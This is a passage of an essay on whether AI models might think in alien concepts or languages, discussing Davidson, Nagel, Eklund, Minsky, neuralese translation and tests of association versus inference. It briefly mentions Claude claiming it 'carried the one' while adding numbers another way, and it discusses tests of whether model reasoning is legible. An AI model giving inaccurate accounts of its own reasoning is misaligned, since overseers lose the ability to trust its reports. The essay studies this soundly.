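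The last part of the argument is that we can only begin to interpret an unknown language by assuming that its speakers are right about most things and matching their sentences to the facts. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. We need it because we can't learn what the speakers believe until we understand their words, and we can't understand their words without knowing roughly what they believe. We make a similar assumption in our own language. Suppose two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each.) If he can see the boat well, he probably hasn't mistaken its rig and just uses "yawl" differently. His friend works out what he means by assuming that he believes something sensible.

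Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. He accepted that translation can partly fail, since a language may have words that ours can't match, and that we can say clearly where it fails if it succeeds nearly everywhere else. But he thought that even in such cases, nothing forces us to decide whether the speakers have different concepts or just different opinions.

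The argument from charity covers only some of the ways a mind can differ. Interpreting Claude charitably helps readers understand its claim that it carried the one, but not how it actually added the numbers.

Familiar vocabulary also doesn't prove that a speaker has familiar concepts. Davidson imagined a minister who orders people to stop talking about feelings and to name bodily states instead. They might obey but use the new words in the old way, so the words alone don't show whether anyone's concepts have changed. A language model might instead use our old words for something new. Its agreement with us on most topics is evidence against that, though weaker evidence than a stranger's agreement would be, because of the model's training.

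### People who never grow past nine

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could talk to us about many things, but could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of their philosophers argued that it makes no sense to speak of truths they could never grasp, we would know he was wrong. Nagel saw no reason why we couldn't be in the same position relative to more capable beings.

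A supporter of Davidson can answer that Nagel's nine-year-olds share most of our everyday beliefs, so theirs is the partial failure of translation that Davidson allowed. But Davidson explicitly set aside cases in which translation works in only one direction, and Nagel's is one of them, because we can translate everything the nine-year-olds say but they can't translate everything we say.

Nagel's example of people with a permanent mental age of nine is strong evidence that there can be truths we are unable to understand. It is weaker evidence against Davidson's conclusion about what we could recognise. But suppose an adult writes a page of equations and builds a radio from it, and after someone alters a line, the next radio doesn't work. The people in Nagel's example could tell that the page contained useful information, even if no one could explain it to them.

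The deletion and rewriting tests for strange reasoning check whether a passage matters and whether a plain-English version can replace it. If it matters and no plain-English version can replace it, the passage contains something nobody has translated yet, but the tests can't show that nobody ever will. Nine-year-olds would get the same result from a page in a foreign language, even if they could have learned that language.

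### Languages built from other parts

Davidson and Nagel were mostly concerned with what a language can express. Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, asks in his book *Alien Structure* (2024) whether a language could be made of different kinds of parts. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), he calls one language alien relative to another if it has extra kinds of expression, not just new words, or extra ways of combining expressions.

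Two systems of logic provide an ordinary example. Propositional logic treats "Socrates is wise" as a single unit, P. It can combine P with other whole sentences but can't break it into parts. Predicate logic separates Socrates from his wisdom, so it can show why "All philosophers are wise" and "Socrates is a philosopher" together imply that he is wise. Propositional logic can't show this because it represents the three sentences as unrelated letters.

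Eklund's more extreme case is a *thoroughly* alien language, which has none of our kinds of expression. In his story, an explorer returns from a planet whose inhabitants have successful science and a language without nouns, verbs or adjectives. She learns their language and teaches some of them ours. They learn when to use our sentences but find it incredible that the world could contain what would make them true, such as objects with properties.

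Leaving out nouns would not be enough to make a language radically different from ours. *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* (Eklund) takes an example from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which people say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" where we would say that the moon rose above the river. The sentence is odd, but it still depends on verbs.

A possible example of a thoroughly alien language is a flat one, in which every word is of the same kind and a sentence is a string of words. "Socrates Plato" would be a complete sentence. But we can easily suppose it means that Socrates taught Plato, and then the language looks like English with the verb left out. Eklund calls this the disguise objection.

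Anyone who offers an example of an alien language faces a dilemma. If they write "αβγ" and explain it in English, the explanation suggests that the sentence's meaning was familiar all along. If they explain it only in the alien language, we may doubt that it means anything. Eklund doesn't think this counts strongly against the existence of alien languages, and he would find it surprising if the languages we happen to know included every possible kind. But the dilemma does make alien languages hard to identify, even for someone looking at one.

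Mahant (2025), in *Alien Structure*, a review with the same title as the book, points out that if sentences that look nothing like English can express ordinary thoughts, then ordinary English might also express alien ones. Mahant notes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's proposal that the content of AI-generated text may be alien in this sense. Eklund, in the draft chapter *AI and Alien Languages*, also finds some reason to think that AI systems differ from us in ways that matter to theories of language.

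Suppose that when a model wrote "Paris is in France", it was really describing which words tend to follow which. The sentence would look the same, so to tell the difference, a reader would have to study how the model used it and what else the model could do. Even this meaning would not be alien by Eklund's standard, because English can express it.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, denies that any language is alien in Eklund's sense. If angels use the word "flurg" for something we have no word for, we can introduce a word and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had anticipated this and answered that we would refer to the thing without representing it as the angels do. Richardson replies that we could also stipulate that our word has the same logical form as theirs. This seems too easy, since nobody using the new word would know what that form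 was.

Richardson accepts that something would be missing, and says it would be missing from our minds. We could know that "flurg" means whatever the angels mean by it, but hearing the word wouldn't make us think the thought. On this account, a language is alien if directly understanding it takes mental abilities that human languages don't require. This version is easier to investigate because researchers can test what people can learn, as they did with the grandmasters.

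### Why different minds might think alike

There may be fewer ways to think than these arguments suggest. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that we could talk with aliens who wanted to cooperate. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and so will need symbols for objects, causes and goals. He also argued that some ideas are so much simpler than their alternatives that almost any search will find them first.

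Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers that follow a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand possible machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in a loop. All the rest repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer. This is a kind of counting, and it suggests that anything that tries simple processes will come across the beginnings of arithmetic.

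Arithmetic also resists small changes. Someone who removes the number 4 has to decide what 2 + 2 is. If it is 5, then 5 becomes even, and so do 7 and 9. After enough repairs, they have only renamed the old numbers. Minsky thought this explained why people who differ in other ways agree perfectly about numbers.

He applied the same idea to a worry like Quine's. Two people could in theory mean different things by "green" and never notice, but one of the meanings would probably be far more complicated, so both people would have learned the simpler one.

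Minsky went further and expected aliens to have something like nouns for objects, verbs for changes, and clauses within clauses. He argued that a mind that took in each scene as a whole could hardly learn from experience, because no two scenes are identical. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about a quadrillion, and a mind has to group some features into objects to recognise anything it has seen before.

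Minsky called his own arguments very weak and accepted that they might fail for beings who had developed far beyond us. A more basic objection is that simplicity depends on the machine. Column addition is simple for a person with a pencil, while GPT-J represents numbers on several circles. GPT-J relies partly on a kind of number system that Minsky dismissed as useless for keeping track of real things, in which different numbers count as the same. For example, if 139 equalled 145, then 6 would equal 0, and 4 + 5 would equal 3. In the system GPT-J uses, 5, 15 and 25 count as the same. The model shares arithmetic with people, as Minsky predicted, but uses a different method.

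The linguists Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull have argued that extraterrestrial languages may also use Merge, the operation in human grammar that joins two items into a unit. It can join "stay" and "home", then join the result with "will" to make "will stay home", and so on without limit. They think Merge is likely to evolve because nothing simpler could build so many structures.

The best objection is that we know of only one species whose language clearly works this way. Irene Pepperberg, who studies parrots, told Scientific American that other animals communicate in more varied ways than people assume, including some that we can't perceive. Birds see ultraviolet light and dogs learn about the world by smell, though both evolved on the same planet as us. Merge is also a very general requirement. Heptapod B would probably meet it, since its writers combine signs into larger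 figures. Very different minds could therefore share this kind of grammar.

Language models' use of nouns and clauses can't settle the dispute, because they learned it from people. The codes that some networks invent for themselves are better evidence, but researchers need a way to work out what they mean.

### Matching messages by what a listener believes

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) built a translator for such codes. They trained pairs of agents to play cooperative games while exchanging messages, each a list of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross the same junction without colliding. The researchers called these messages, which no one had designed or could read, "neuralese".

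Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so there were no translated texts to learn from. The researchers instead treated two messages as equivalent if they would give a listener the same beliefs about what the speaker saw. This is close to Davidson's starting point, because it matches the messages to a world that both sides share.

Suppose a car is equally likely to be before, at or past the junction. When it is at the junction, the agent sends a certain message m 90% of the time. In either of the other places, it sends m 5% of the time. A human driver says "at the junction" 8% of the time when that is true and 1% of the time in each of the other places, and says "okay" half the time wherever he is. A listener who knows these habits can work out how likely each position is:

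| Position | After m | After "at the junction" | After "okay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the junction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| At the junction | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Past the junction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

For "at the junction", the middle figure is 0.08 / (0.01 + 0.08 + 0.01) = 0.80. The translator then measures how far the beliefs after a human phrase w are from the beliefs after m, by adding up over all positions x

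p(x | m) × ln [p(x | m) / p(x | w)]

The total is zero if the beliefs are identical. For "at the junction" it is

0.9 × ln (0.9 / 0.8) + 2 × 0.05 × ln (0.05 / 0.1) ≈ 0.04

and for "okay" it is about 0.70, so the translator chooses "at the junction". A translator that looked for the phrase people use most often in the same situations would choose "okay", which tells the listener nothing. The full method also averages the score over everything the listener might see for itself.

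Andreas and colleagues proved that good translations in this sense also lead to good decisions. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the score is at most D, a listener who makes the best choice given the translation earns on average at most √(2D) less than one who knows the original code. For "at the junction", this limit is about 0.27.

The method worked well in games about colours but much less well in the driving game. The researchers used a program that imitated human listeners and had it guess which of two situations a driving message came from. It was right 57% of the time with translated messages and 77% of the time with messages that people had written, where chance was 50%. So the translator recovered some of the content, but most of it was lost or had never been there in a form that people use.

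The method has more trouble when the speaker and listener categorise things differently. In a version of the researchers' example, the speaker sees a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon and has a word for each. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", but has only the words "few", for shapes with few sides, and "many".

No translation of "hexagon" is right. "Many" scores ln 2, or 0.69, because it leaves the listener undecided between the hexagon and the octagon, with a 50% chance of pulling the wrong lever. With "few", the listener pulls the right lever every time, but only because it wrongly believes the shape is a triangle. The researchers preferred "many" because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what the agents were saying.

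Researchers can see a mismatch like this because even the best available word scores poorly. It is the partial failure that Davidson allowed, and an English speaker could fix it by saying "many-sided and large". Other mismatches would not show up, because researchers have to list the situations that a message might be about and could leave out something relevant. If they listed shapes only by number of sides, but the agents' messages also depended on texture, a translation could get a perfect score and still miss part of the meaning.

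The score also can't distinguish "rabbit" from "rabbit part", which is Quine's problem. Rabbits and attached rabbit parts are always present together, so both terms lead to the same beliefs about the situation.

### Inferring or only associating

A reader could translate every sentence correctly and still be wrong about how one thought leads to the next. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate ideas and never infer one from another.

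Concluding that the ground is wet after learning that it rained last night is an inference, while thinking of lawyers on hearing "unscrupulous" is an association. The two differ in what can change them. If a person eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then vomits, the smell may make her feel sick for years. Telling her that someone had poisoned that particular plate won't help, even though it gives her a good reason to think lutefisk is safe. Two things can weaken such a link: extinction, which means meeting the smell repeatedly without getting sick, and counterconditioning, which means coming to associate the smell with something pleasant.

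If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a step in thinking, and reasons can't, the step is probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to the ways people change language models. Suppose a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously". Further pretraining on ordinary text, where the two words rarely occur together, will break the link, which resembles extinction. Training with human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response. Changing the sampling temperature affects every response at once, so they don't count it as a direct change to any one step.

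Conversation is the difficult case. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model will pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like association. But they hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, must be in its weights, which a conversation doesn't change. On their view, a statement in the prompt can't become a belief, so it can't be the model's reason for anything.

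This is the weakest step in the argument. Some people with brain injuries can't form lasting memories but can still follow an argument and draw a conclusion before they forget it, so they must be holding the premises temporarily. A model's activations might also hold premises temporarily, and the experiments on Claude's J-space suggest that they hold intermediate results. The argument also makes the thesis hard to test, because it rules out in advance, as evidence, whatever a model does in response to reasons in a conversation.

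If we drop that restriction, several kinds of behaviour would count against the thesis. For example, researchers could vary separately whether a conclusion follows and whether it sounds familiar:

| | Familiar conclusion | Strange conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | All birds have feathers. Sparrows are birds. So sparrows have feathers. | All birds have wheels. Sparrows are birds. So sparrows have wheels. |
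| Doesn't follow | All birds have feathers. Sparrows have feathers. So sparrows are birds. | All birds have wheels. Buses have wheels. So buses are birds. |

A model that only associated ideas should accept the familiar conclusions and reject the strange ones when asked whether they follow. A model that inferred should accept both arguments in the top row and neither in the bottom row. People's answers mix these two patterns, which psychologists call belief bias, so a mixed result would look human. A model might also answer correctly because it had memorised the pattern of such exercises. But on one of the accounts of inference that Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, moving from premises to a conclusion because of their form, regardless of content, counts as inference.

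Researchers could also withdraw a reason to test whether a model is inferring or only associating words. Suppose a prompt says that a witness saw Anna's car at the station on Monday, and the model concludes that she caught the train. The next message says that the witness had mixed up the days. A model that inferred its conclusion from the sighting should drop it and keep any conclusions that rested on other evidence. If the model had only associated the words, there would be no reason to expect such a selective change, and repeating "Anna", "car" and "station" might even strengthen the link to the train.

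Claude's failure to keep a forbidden concept out of its activations fits association better than inference. Similarly, the smell of lutefisk can still cause nausea in someone who knows it is harmless. But people also fail to keep forbidden concepts out of their thoughts, even though they can make inferences.

Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude doesn't show whether the model infers or merely associates, because a chain of associations from "ant" to "6" would explain the new answer equally well. The unwritten steps from 4 + 17 to 21, 42 and 49 are harder to explain by association, because the model would need a stored link for each combination of numbers and operations. The philosopher Cameron Buckner rejects a sharp boundary between the two and treats inference as a refined form of association. If he is right, experiments like these would measure how far a model's thinking has moved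 from association towards inference, and researchers could place people on the same scale.
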